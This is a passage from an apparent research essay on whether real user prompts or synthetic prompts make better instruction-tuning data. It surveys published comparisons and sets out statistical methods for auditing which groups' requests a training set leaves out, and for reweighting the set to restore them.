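Llama 3 wrote Magpie's answers, while older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models wrote WildChat's. To test how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues kept their Magpie prompts but had Qwen2-7B write the answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.7 to 15.0, which removed about 95% of the lead over WildChat. The Arena-Hard score fell only from 14.9 to 13.7, and most of the lead remained. The answers could therefore explain nearly all of Magpie's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 but rather little of it on Arena-Hard.

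In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts. They compared six of these models as teachers by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each. Llama scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on answers from Cohere's Command R+ and 41.0 when trained on answers from Qwen2.5-72B. This range of almost 28 points is wider than the gap between any two sets in the table above, although Feuer and Hegde used a different judge. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with fixed answers, scores ranged only from 29% to 33%.

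The same finding makes the paper's best-known result weaker evidence in favor of real prompts. Feuer and Hegde's training mix, RE-WILD, outperformed the Tülu 3 SFT set on average across nine benchmarks with about 40% as many examples. Two thirds of RE-WILD is WildChat prompts with answers from Qwen2.5-72B, and the rest is exam questions and synthetic algebra problems. They wrote no new prompts and credit the improvement to their choice of answering model.

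The fine-tuned models closely copied their teachers' use of headings, lists and bold text. Feuer and Hegde conclude that models easily learn a thorough, clear style from their teachers, but gain knowledge and mathematical skill only when the data targets them. A model judge that gives high scores to this style will do so whoever wrote the prompts. Feuer and Hegde often agreed with the judge when they read samples themselves, so its preference isn't arbitrary. But its scores can't show whether an answer solved the problem of the person who asked.

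A model may also learn more easily from text generated by closely related models. Feuer and Hegde got better results when the answers came from the base model's own family. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found something similar for text generated without any prompt. Text from the same model or a close relative helped most, and the generating model's capability didn't explain which text was useful. Magpie's answers had this advantage over WildChat's GPT answers, because they came from Llama 3 models and were used to train another Llama 3 model.

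### Comparisons that hold more constant

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, come closest to isolating the effect of the prompts. They took users' first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and answered them with the same models that generated two of the Magpie datasets. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of human and Magpie prompts and tested it on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers in 80 short conversations from 1 to 10.

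| Answers written by | Examples in each set | Human prompts | Magpie prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the difference comes solely from the prompts. Their selection method leaves some doubt, because they cut the human set to size by keeping the examples whose answers a model scored highest. For the first row, they kept only the top 11%. This followed Magpie's own practice, but stricter selection can improve a set regardless of who wrote its prompts.

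Even if the prompts account for the whole difference between the human and Magpie results, changing the answers had a larger effect. Training on the LMSYS prompts gave scores of no more than 4.15 with the chatbots' original answers and 6.82 with answers from Llama 3.1 405B. That gain of 2.7 points is about four times the difference between human and Magpie prompts.

Human prompts didn't do better with every base model. In further runs, which didn't use the same model to answer both sets of prompts, human prompts did better with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B but worse with OLMo 2 13B, where they scored 6.49 against 6.85 for Magpie. Ma and colleagues note that this Magpie set contained longer conversations, while their own set had single exchanges. With OLMo 2, human prompts scored higher on the first turn and lower on the second.

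*Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (Tang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared WildChat with Magpie using 10,000 examples from each, but did not match the models that wrote the answers.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Llama 3 8B, Magpie | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.1 | 61.2 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 36.6 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
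| AlpacaEval 2 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 11.2 | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 19.1 | 63.4 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.2 | 43.3 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Average | 27.2 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

Magpie has the higher average with Llama as the base model and WildChat has the higher average with Qwen, but each lead depends on a single test. Without MMLU, WildChat would lead slightly with Llama, and without MATH, Magpie would lead slightly with Qwen. Magpie leads consistently only on the two tests that use a model as judge.

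Tang and colleagues also tested whether more realistic prompts make better training data. They had a Llama model sort Magpie prompts into realistic and unrealistic ones, then trained Llama 3 8B separately on 10,000 of each. The model trained on realistic prompts scored higher on all five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 (13.3 against 10.2) and school mathematics (57.9 against 53.4).

A model wrote every prompt in both groups, so this result is weaker evidence for real users' prompts than it appears. "Realistic" meant that the request arose from a specific situation. The classifier was instructed to reject basic factual questions, such as what the capital of China is, even though people do ask them. The result therefore supports basing prompts on situations, which a generator can also do. The team's own synthetic prompts came from a simulated society whose members were modelled on 1,000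 real profiles from the social network X. On average, these prompts outperformed both WildChat and Magpie with both base models.

### Each source helps with what it covers

The Tülu 3 team removed one kind of data at a time from its SFT set and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest.

| Removed from the set | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | School mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
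| Nothing | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Persona prompts | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

Removing WildChat lowered the average by 1.2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since five training runs on the full set with different random seeds differed by at most 0.3 points. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval 2, the test most like ordinary chat. But the team removed the 100,000 WildChat examples without replacing them, so the model also lost GPT-4's answers to those prompts. The experiment therefore shows that WildChat was useful, but it doesn't show that synthetic chat prompts would have been less useful.

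The persona prompts mattered most for IFEval, and the team had written some of them using IFEval's constraints. Removing the persona prompts slightly improved the AlpacaEval 2 score. In Magpie, adding 150,000 prompts on mathematics, code and reasoning similarly raised the school mathematics score from 47.9 to 63.1. In these experiments, training mainly improved the skills that the prompts exercised. A model could stay weak at a kind of request that no prompts cover, and nobody would notice if no benchmark tested it.

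Prompt sources can also leave subtler traces in a trained model. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes pairs of user simulators, each trained on a different dataset of real conversations. Both simulators in a pair received the same intents and talked to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations identified the dataset behind a simulator 59–75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect on an assistant may be weaker, because a simulator learns to write the user's messages, while an assistant usually learns only from the responses.

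### What the same money buys

Comparisons with equal numbers of examples don't account for the low cost of synthetic data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness example about one cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and then DPO.

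Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000, though most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only with Llama and Qwen, and never overtook it on summarising. Mixing the two at $13,000 usually gave worse results than using the better kind alone.

This is a strong practical argument for synthetic preference data, but not necessarily for synthetic prompts, because the prompts, answers and labels all changed together. The $1.30 is an estimate of what people charge to hold conversations and choose between answers. A developer who already has a chat log can have models answer and label its prompts for little more than a fully synthetic set would cost. The helpfulness test also took its questions from Anthropic's early dialogue dataset, which only 143 people produced, and another model judged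 the answers.

### Why average scores can't settle whom a model serves

Let $q_g$ be the share of test questions that come from group $g$, and $s_g$ the model's score on them. The overall score is

$$S=\sum_g q_g\,s_g.$$

Suppose that about eight of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2, or 1%, come from one group. If a new training set lowers the model's win rate on those instructions by 20 percentage points, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues report a sampling error of about 1.2 points for their models, so nobody would notice the drop. Publishing a separate score for the group wouldn't help much, because the standard error for eight instructions is about 18 points when the win rate is near 50%. If nobody from the group contributed to the test, the overall score wouldn't reflect the group's loss at all.

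Averages can also hide a lost skill. The copy of OLMo 2 that Barbero and colleagues trained on generated examples did worse at following precise instructions, which was visible only because a benchmark for that skill already existed.

The comparisons between prompt sources break down results by benchmark or task, not by who is asking. Xu and colleagues ran some fairness tests, but these measure things such as whether a model recognises a stereotype, not whether it helps the people concerned. They also compared their model with Meta's own chat model rather than with one trained on real users' prompts.

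There is a little more evidence about users' language. Ma and colleagues translated their human prompts into Japanese and trained several models on them. The models learned to follow Japanese instructions and did well at creative writing, role play and science, but remained weak on questions that required knowledge of Japanese culture. Since the prompts came from English-language chats, the study doesn't show whether Japanese users' own prompts would have corrected this weakness. The rewritten prompts that Mora and colleagues tested also began as English requests, so their study has the same limit.

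Seshadri and colleagues measured results by group, but they tested one existing assistant, so their study can't show whether different training prompts would have narrowed the gap between AAVE speakers and speakers of Standard American English.

### Whether strong models need every kind of prompt

Models generalise, which is a good reason to worry less about coverage. A model can learn to write letters to landlords without seeing an example of every kind. Xu and colleagues found that training on more of the same data soon brought little improvement. Their model scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie examples and 23.0 after training on 3 million. Today's leading models are also far more capable than the 7- to 13-billion-parameter models in these comparisons and probably need fewer examples of each kind of request.

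Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn principles from prompts very different from the situations it later faces. Training older Claude models to give ethical advice also improved their own conduct, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the conduct test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. In this experiment, close coverage of the test cases was neither necessary nor enough for better conduct.

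Anthropic's later experience is less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because a method can generalise well in one case and fail in many others. But developers have to test whether principles carry over to people whose requests are missing from the training set.

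Whether the source of prompts matters probably depends on what the model has to learn. A rule against blackmail applies to every user, so examples from a few situations may be enough. A good general style also seems to transfer easily from one set of prompts to another. But someone who asks in Tamil about a disputed inheritance needs a model with local knowledge, such as which law applies, and a principle about honesty or fairness doesn't provide that. The model may have learned the law in pre-training and need only a little practice in using it. If it didn't, a few more Tamil prompts won't help unless their answers contain the missing facts.

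Some requests also require the model to recognise what a person means. A model that can answer legal questions correctly may still misread a short message that mixes Tamil and English. Real prompts seem most likely to help here, because they contain the wording the model has to interpret. None of the training comparisons above tests this directly.

### The missing experiment

A decisive test would train copies of one base model on training sets that differ only in where the prompts came from. Researchers would first choose a reference population, then collect a random sample of its real prompts and generate an equal number of synthetic ones. One model would write all the answers under the same instructions. Neither set would go through a quality filter, since a filter could favour one source. Training each version with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

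A third set would contain synthetic prompts with the same mix of tasks and languages as the real ones. If a model trained on this set did as well as the model trained on real prompts, the mix would matter more than who wrote the prompts. If it did worse, the difference would have to come from something else about real requests, such as their phrasing or the details people mention.

The choice of answering model could hide an effect of prompt source. If that model writes poor Tamil, both training sets will contain poor Tamil, and real Tamil prompts will seem no better than synthetic ones. The researchers could repeat the experiment with another answering model and have fluent speakers check a sample of the answers.

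People from each group would then bring their own new requests and compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Let $w_g$ be the share of comparisons in which group $g$ prefers the model trained on real prompts. If missing requests do harm, $w_g$ should be highest for the groups whose needs the synthetic prompts cover least. If models generalise well enough, $w_g$ should be close to 50% for every group. A share of 60% in all groups would mean that real prompts are better training data in general, which is a different claim from saying that missing users are harmed.

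Detecting a true preference of 55%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, takes about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 784$$

independent comparisons per group. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assume for a human-labelled example, this would cost about $1,000 per group, though recruiting speakers of less common languages would probably cost more. The training is also affordable, since most of the runs by Ma and colleagues took less than a day on four or eight GPUs.

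Preferences alone would not be enough, because people can prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong. For tasks with a clear outcome, such as changing an order, the researchers could record whether the person succeeded. For the inheritance dispute, the person asking could judge whether the answer dealt with her family's situation, but a lawyer would have to check the legal advice.

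## Measuring whose requests are missing

Without training a model, a developer can audit a prompt set for neglected groups by comparing its requests with those each group makes. The auditor chooses whose requests the set should represent, labels the need behind each request, and compares the set's mix of needs with each group's. The auditor also looks separately for rare needs and has people test the labels.

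### Choosing the reference population

The reference population is the people whose requests the set should represent. For a general assistant, it could be current users, all adults in the countries where the product is available, or the people the company hopes to attract next. The developer should choose the population before comparing anything, because otherwise they can easily pick whichever one makes the set look best.

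The sampling method also affects whether people, conversations or messages count equally. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, reports that some analyses drew a random sample of Claude's replies and then kept one per conversation. Long conversations were therefore more likely to be selected than short ones.

OpenAI's Signals statistics can serve as a reference for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. The first release of the data gave the share of each topic's messages that came from each age group. An audit needs the reverse, the share of each group's messages on each topic, which follows from Bayes' rule:

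$$P(\text{topic}\mid\text{group})=\frac{P(\text{group}\mid\text{topic})\,P(\text{topic})}{P(\text{group})}.$$

For example, practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026, and people aged 65 and over sent 2.7% of all requests. If they sent 5% of the requests for practical guidance, those requests would make up about 52% of all the requests they sent. The result is approximate because the age figures leave out people who didn't give their age. OpenAI broke topics down by age and by gender in that release, but not by both together, so an auditor couldn't do the same calculation for older women.

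### Labelling needs in private conversations

A useful label names what the person is trying to do, such as contesting a will. The list of labels should come from real requests by every group in the reference population, much as the Warsaw researchers took their categories from students' questions. A list based on the synthetic prompts would have no label for a need missing from those prompts.

The list also needs an option for requests that don't fit. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it has no evidence. If a researcher asked for each user's attitude to running, Claude might decide that someone who only wanted book recommendations dislikes running. OpenAI's topic classifier can answer "other" or "unclear". If these answers are much more common for one group,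 the list may leave out some of that group's needs.

Most real requests are in company logs that outsiders can't read, and users may not want employees to read them either. Clio uses Claude to read them instead. Claude summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

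In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. The method can reveal differences between groups, such as that conversations in Japanese and Chinese are more often about elder care.

In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. Each group received totals and cluster descriptions based on about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

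Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a need is. Clustering may split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. An auditor can use clusters to discover needs, then use a fixed list of labels to count how often each need appears.

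### Comparing needs by group

Let $p_i$ be the share of a group's requests that express need $i$, and $q_i$ the share of prompts in the training set that do. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

The distance between the mix of needs in a prompt set and the mix in a group's requests is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no needs in common. It equals the fraction of prompts a developer would have to replace to make the set match the group.

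In the invented example below, group A contains 80% of people and group B contains 20%, and everyone sends the same number of requests.

| Need | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Writing | 30% | 15% | 27% | 25% |
| Information | 35% | 30% | 34% | 33% |
| Health or family advice | 5% | 50% | 14% | 2% |
| **Distance from synthetic set** | **0.10** | **0.48** | **0.15** | |

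For the whole population, the distance is half of (0.15 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.12), or 0.15. For group B, it is half of (0.35 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.48), or 0.48. The developer would have to replace 15 of every 100 prompts to match the whole population, but 48 to match group B.

The pooled figure hides this partly because group B is small and partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The set's share of writing is five percentage points too low for group A and ten points too high for group B, but the pooled share is off by only two points.

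Another common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence also runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.012 for group A, 0.320 for group B and 0.049 for everyone. Group B's divergence is 27 times group A's, while its total variation distance is only about five times as large. Some researchers report the square root of the divergence, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

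The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, is useful on its own for measuring missing requests because it grows quickly when people often ask for something that the set rarely contains. In the example, it is 0.05 for group A and 2.02 for group B. It becomes infinite if the set has no prompts for a need, so researchers usually add a small number to every count. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite without this adjustment.

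Chance alone also produces some distance. Two random samples of 100 requests from group B would differ by about 0.09 on average. An auditor should therefore measure the distance between two samples of real requests before judging the distance to a synthetic set.

A large distance doesn't prove that a group's requests are absent. If the synthetic set has two million prompts, 2% of them is still 40,000 requests for advice. To check whether these are enough, the auditor can measure coverage, the share of a group's requests for which the training set has enough similar prompts. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be a sample of the group's requests and $N(x_j)$ the number of training prompts similar to $x_j$. If the auditor considers $m$ similar prompts enough, coverage is

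$$C_g=\frac{\text{number of requests with }N(x_j)\ge m}{n}.$$

If the 40,000 prompts were all about diets and sleep, coverage would be low for people asking how to care for a parent after a stroke, even though the set has thousands of prompts labelled "health or family advice". Someone also has to decide which prompts count as similar to a request and how many are enough. The right number depends on how well the model already handles such requests.

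### Looking for rare needs

A need that occurs once in 10,000 requests will often be missing from a sample of 10,000. The probability is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

If a type of request makes up one in 10,000 user requests, an auditor needs to sample about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Its absence from a smaller sample is therefore weak evidence that nobody has the need. Estimating its share with a standard error of 10% of that share takes about 100 occurrences, which requires about a million requests.

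Sampling each group separately is much more efficient. If everyone with the need belongs to a group that sends 1% of all requests, one in 100 of that group's requests involves the need. A sample of 10,000 requests from the group should then contain about 100 examples.

Privacy protections make rare needs harder to see. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a need that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum cluster size. With that minimum, 25 conversations would be too few to form their own cluster.

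Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a rare need may also end up under a description of something else. After the Imperial College test, the company said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This will protect users better but hide more rare needs. The 2025 ChatGPT study applied a similar rule to some of its results. United Nations University says those results covered only groups of 100 or more.

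OpenAI adds random noise to the counts in Signals, a technique from differential privacy that makes it difficult to learn anything about a particular message. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so an error of five messages hardly changes a count of 10,000 but could halve a count of ten. OpenAI warns that figures based on few messages, such as the share of each topic in each US state, are less precise.

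An auditor who knows about a need can search the training set for it. The lawyer in Jaffna could list ten kinds of inheritance dispute, and the auditor could search the prompts for each one. The developer has the whole training set, so neither sampling nor privacy thresholds would hide relevant prompts, though a search could still miss those with unusual wording.

### Testing the labels

A small error rate can greatly inflate the count of a rare need. If 100 requests in a million express the need, a model that recognises 95 of them but wrongly labels 1% of the others will produce about 10,000 false matches. The need will appear about 100 times as common as it is, and fewer than 1% of the labelled requests will express it. People have to read a sample of the matches before anyone uses the total.

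Errors that vary by language can also distort measurements of common needs. For *INJONGO* (Yu, Alabi and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of 16 African languages wrote 3,200 requests per language for 40 purposes, such as transferring money or finding a recipe. A Xhosa speaker, for example, replaced a transfer between two American banks with a transfer of 200 rand between two South African banks.

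GPT-4o correctly identified the purpose of 70.6% of requests in the African languages, compared with about 81% in English. Models trained on labelled examples reached 93.7% in the African languages, so the requests were clear enough to classify. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can't assume they do equally well in every language. Writing the requests cost between $1,555 and $2,838 per language, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

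Mislabelling can distort the measured shortfall in one type of request more than it distorts the overall distance. If a model labels half of group B's requests for advice as requests for information, and makes no other mistakes, the distance falls only from 0.48 to 0.45, but the shortfall in advice prompts appears to be 23 percentage points instead of 48.

Clio's accuracy looks much more even, ranging from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English across 15 languages. But Claude both wrote and classified the test conversations, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on misspelt messages or messages that mix languages. When Tamkin and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen real conversations with Claude's summaries, they judged 93% accurate. In the wider review, which also included conversations flagged as potentially harmful, the most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in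 a long conversation.

The best way to check a model's labels is to have fluent speakers label a random sample from each group without seeing the model's answers. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) reports a weaker check, in which people confirmed 104 of a model's 117 labels across seven languages, including Igbo and Yoruba. They saw the model's answers first, which may have made them more likely to agree. The average of 17 labels per language was also too small to show whether accuracy differed between languages.

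The 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues also tested OpenAI's classifiers on a small sample. It used 149 WildChat conversations, so a language that made up 5% of them would have contributed about seven. The human labellers' agreement on topics was only 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement is not necessarily all human error, because many requests fit more than one label.

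Agreement between several models is not a substitute for this check. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three people and five models which facts about a user should affect the answer to a prompt. On the kappa scale, the models' average agreement with one another was 0.597, the people's agreement with one another was 0.426, and the models' agreement with the people was 0.300. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. An auditor who used one model to check another would have mistaken this shared tendency to mark more facts for accuracy.

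*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found that older models could argue persuasively for wrong hate speech labels, so a convincing explanation isn't good evidence that a label is correct. Some languages have no standard test for measuring such errors. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) considers 15 of 58 African languages fully ready for AI safety benchmarks. It places most other African languages in its lowest category because they lack standard benchmarks for comparing models' performance.

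### Tests that compare the text

Zhao and colleagues tested coverage without labelling users' needs. They trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, for each of several datasets, using its opening user messages. They then measured how well each copy predicted messages from the other datasets.

This cross-likelihood test computes the SFT loss, averaged per token, on the user's words instead of the response. A low loss means either that the training messages helped the model predict the other messages, or that those other messages were easy to predict anyway. The copy trained on an early version of WildChat predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any other copy except those trained on the dataset being predicted. It also came close to the best result on Alpaca and Dolly. Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence of WildChat's broad coverage.

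The test can show that one dataset predicts another well even when the second predicts the first poorly, which a symmetric distance can't show. However, it measures wording as well as need. A model may predict a request for an unfamiliar kind of legal help fairly well because it starts with "Can you help me", and predict a familiar request badly because it contains spelling mistakes.

The overall loss, like an average benchmark score, can hide a small group's results. Reporting the loss for each group would reveal them, but only if the auditor knows which group each message belongs to.

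A second approach asks a judge, either a person or a model, to tell real prompts from synthetic ones. Its best possible accuracy is related to total variation distance. If half the prompts are real, the best judge is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV}).$$

In the example, a judge who saw only the need labels could reach 57.5% accuracy when comparing the set with the whole population's requests. This is close to guessing, even though the set has almost none of the advice that group B wants. If the judge compared the set only with group B's requests, accuracy could reach 74%.

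With the full text, a judge can do much better by using clues unrelated to missing needs. The synthetic questions in the Warsaw study were more than twice as long as the students' questions, so length alone would often have revealed their source. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which requests are missing, and low accuracy may just mean that the judge is poor or that each prompt is believable on its own. A thousand realistic requests for help with Python would all pass as real, although no large population asks only about Python.

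### Comparing simulated and real users

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) criticise one-by-one judgements for this reason. Their framework, realsim, instead compares whole collections of conversations. They selected about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 subjects such as health, finance and job applications. A model summarised what each person was trying to do, and a user simulator then pursued the same task with a chatbot.

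The framework compares the two collections on eight features: the user's intent, feedback, emotion, personal details and knowledge, and the length, style and errors of the messages. For categories such as types of feedback, Liu and colleagues use total variation distance. For counts such as the number of words, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which values must change to turn one distribution into the other. If every simulated conversation were ten words longer than its real counterpart, this distance would be ten.

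The table shows three of the seven simulators tested: GPT-5.2 playing "a human user", GPT-5.2 with a persona suited to the task, and UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

| | Real users | GPT-5.2, general | GPT-5.2, persona | UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's words per conversation | 150 | 659 | 2,102 | 90 |
| Distance in feedback | – | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Distance in personal details | – | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

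Adding a persona made GPT-5.2 write over three times as much and made its disclosure of personal details even less realistic. Most of the prompted simulators also made fewer grammatical errors than real users and gave far more positive feedback. A chatbot that satisfies these simulators may do worse with people who say less and are harder to please. UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but its training data included WildChat, which gave it an advantage in this test.

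The framework can't detect missing needs, because the simulators received their tasks from real users. It only tests whether simulated users ask in the same way as real ones. But it can show how much a short task description leaves out. In one health conversation, a real user asked about a diabetic patient with a cough, a fever and low blood pressure. UserLM, given only the task of getting a diagnosis for a patient, generated a case of a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack.

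The results also depend on a model's labels. Liu and colleagues checked the labelling method on 90 conversations and found a precision of 0.77 for intent, so about 23% of the intent labels it assigned were wrong. They included only conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task, which excludes anyone who just asks a quick question.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to test 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. A model described how each user made requests, responded to answers and gave background information, among other things. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

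The baseline compared each real conversation with one by another real user who had a similar goal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Even the closest simulator differed far more from real users, with divergences of 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing.

When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, they found low divergence for every simulator. Each simulator had received a real user's goal, so its conversations shared subjects and vocabulary with the real ones, which hid the differences in behaviour. An auditor can therefore get a reassuring result by choosing a measure that mainly reflects subject matter.

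### Why diversity isn't enough

Developers often report how diverse their prompts are, but a diverse set can still represent its users badly. In the example with groups A and B, a set split equally among the four needs would be as diverse as possible across those categories. Its distance from group A would be 0.20, twice that of the synthetic set. Its distance from group B would be 0.30, compared with 0.48 for the synthetic set, but only because it happened to contain more requests for advice.

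Real users can also look less diverse than synthetic ones. Zhang, Liu and August had a model extract facts about each user, such as "user is a Java developer", from their conversations. They then scored diversity by how much these facts differed in meaning between users.

| Source of conversations | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| CUPID (synthetic) | 0.649 |
| WildChat, uniform sample of users | 0.656 |
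| PrefEval (synthetic) | 0.689 |
| PersonaLens (synthetic) | 0.706 |
| WildChat, selected for diversity | 0.737 |

The uniform sample of WildChat users was less diverse than two of the three synthetic sets, partly because many WildChat users talked only about coding. A representative sample has to include these users in proportion to their numbers, even though they lower its diversity score.

Zhang, Liu and August raised the score above those of all the synthetic sets by selecting 5,000 varied users from WildChat. They had first limited the pool to English conversations and to users with at least three conversations and 15 turns. These rules helped them find enough information about each person but removed most light users, so the more diverse sample is less representative of the people who used WildChat.

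Mistakes in the extracted facts also affect the scores. The share of facts that human judges rejected or found uncertain was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. In one case, the model labeled someone as learning French because they had asked for a translation. Such errors could make real users seem more or less varied than they are.

### Groups the data can't identify

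An auditor can compare groups only if the data shows who belongs to each one. The public chat logs record too little about their users to show whether blind people, carers or people with little schooling ask for different things.

Guessing who belongs to a group can hide the difference the auditor is looking for. If only 60% of the people a method places in group B belong there, and the rest belong to group A, the measured distance from the synthetic set falls from 0.48 to 0.30. Stricter rules reduce such errors but leave people out. Signals, for example, counts a first name as typical of a gender only if more than 95% of people with that name have that gender. It has only two gender categories, so it can't identify non-binary people.

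A guess about someone's disability, religion or sexuality can also harm them if it is wrong or becomes public. Asking volunteers is safer and usually more accurate. The auditor can recruit people from the group, including some who don't use chatbots, and ask what they last needed help with. Those who use one could also choose to share some conversations. Volunteers may differ from the rest of the group, and may describe their needs differently in a survey than in a private chat.

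A small sample can reveal a serious gap. If 200 randomly chosen people from group B each described one recent request, the auditor could estimate the 50% share for health or family advice to within about seven percentage points. That would be precise enough to show that a prompt set with 2% has far too few of these requests to represent group B.

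## Restoring missing requests

If an audit finds a gap like group B's, the cheapest remedy is reweighting, which makes some of the existing prompts count more than others. Let $p_i$ be the target share of need $i$ and $q_i$ its current share. Every prompt that expresses the need gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 prompts from the invented synthetic set, with the whole population's requests as the target.

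| Need | Target share | Current share | Weight | Prompts | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25% | 40% | 0.63 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Writing | 27% | 25% | 1.08 | 2,500 | 2,700 |
| Information | 34% | 33% | 1.03 | 3,300 | 3,400 |
| Health or family advice | 14% | 2% | 7.00 | 200 | 1,400 |

A developer can multiply each prompt's loss by its weight, or sample prompts in proportion to their weights. Either way, the 200 advice prompts have the influence of 1,400. They are still only 200 prompts, so a mistake in one of them counts seven times as much, and a model trained on them repeatedly may memorise them.

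The effective sample size measures what this costs:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}=\frac{n}{\sum_i p_i^2/q_i}.$$

The sums over $j$ run over prompts and the sum over $i$ runs over needs. In the example, the last sum is 1.78. If results vary equally for every need, an average over the 10,000 reweighted prompts is therefore about as uncertain as an average over 5,600 prompts drawn directly from the target mix. For training, the 5,600 figure is only a rough guide.

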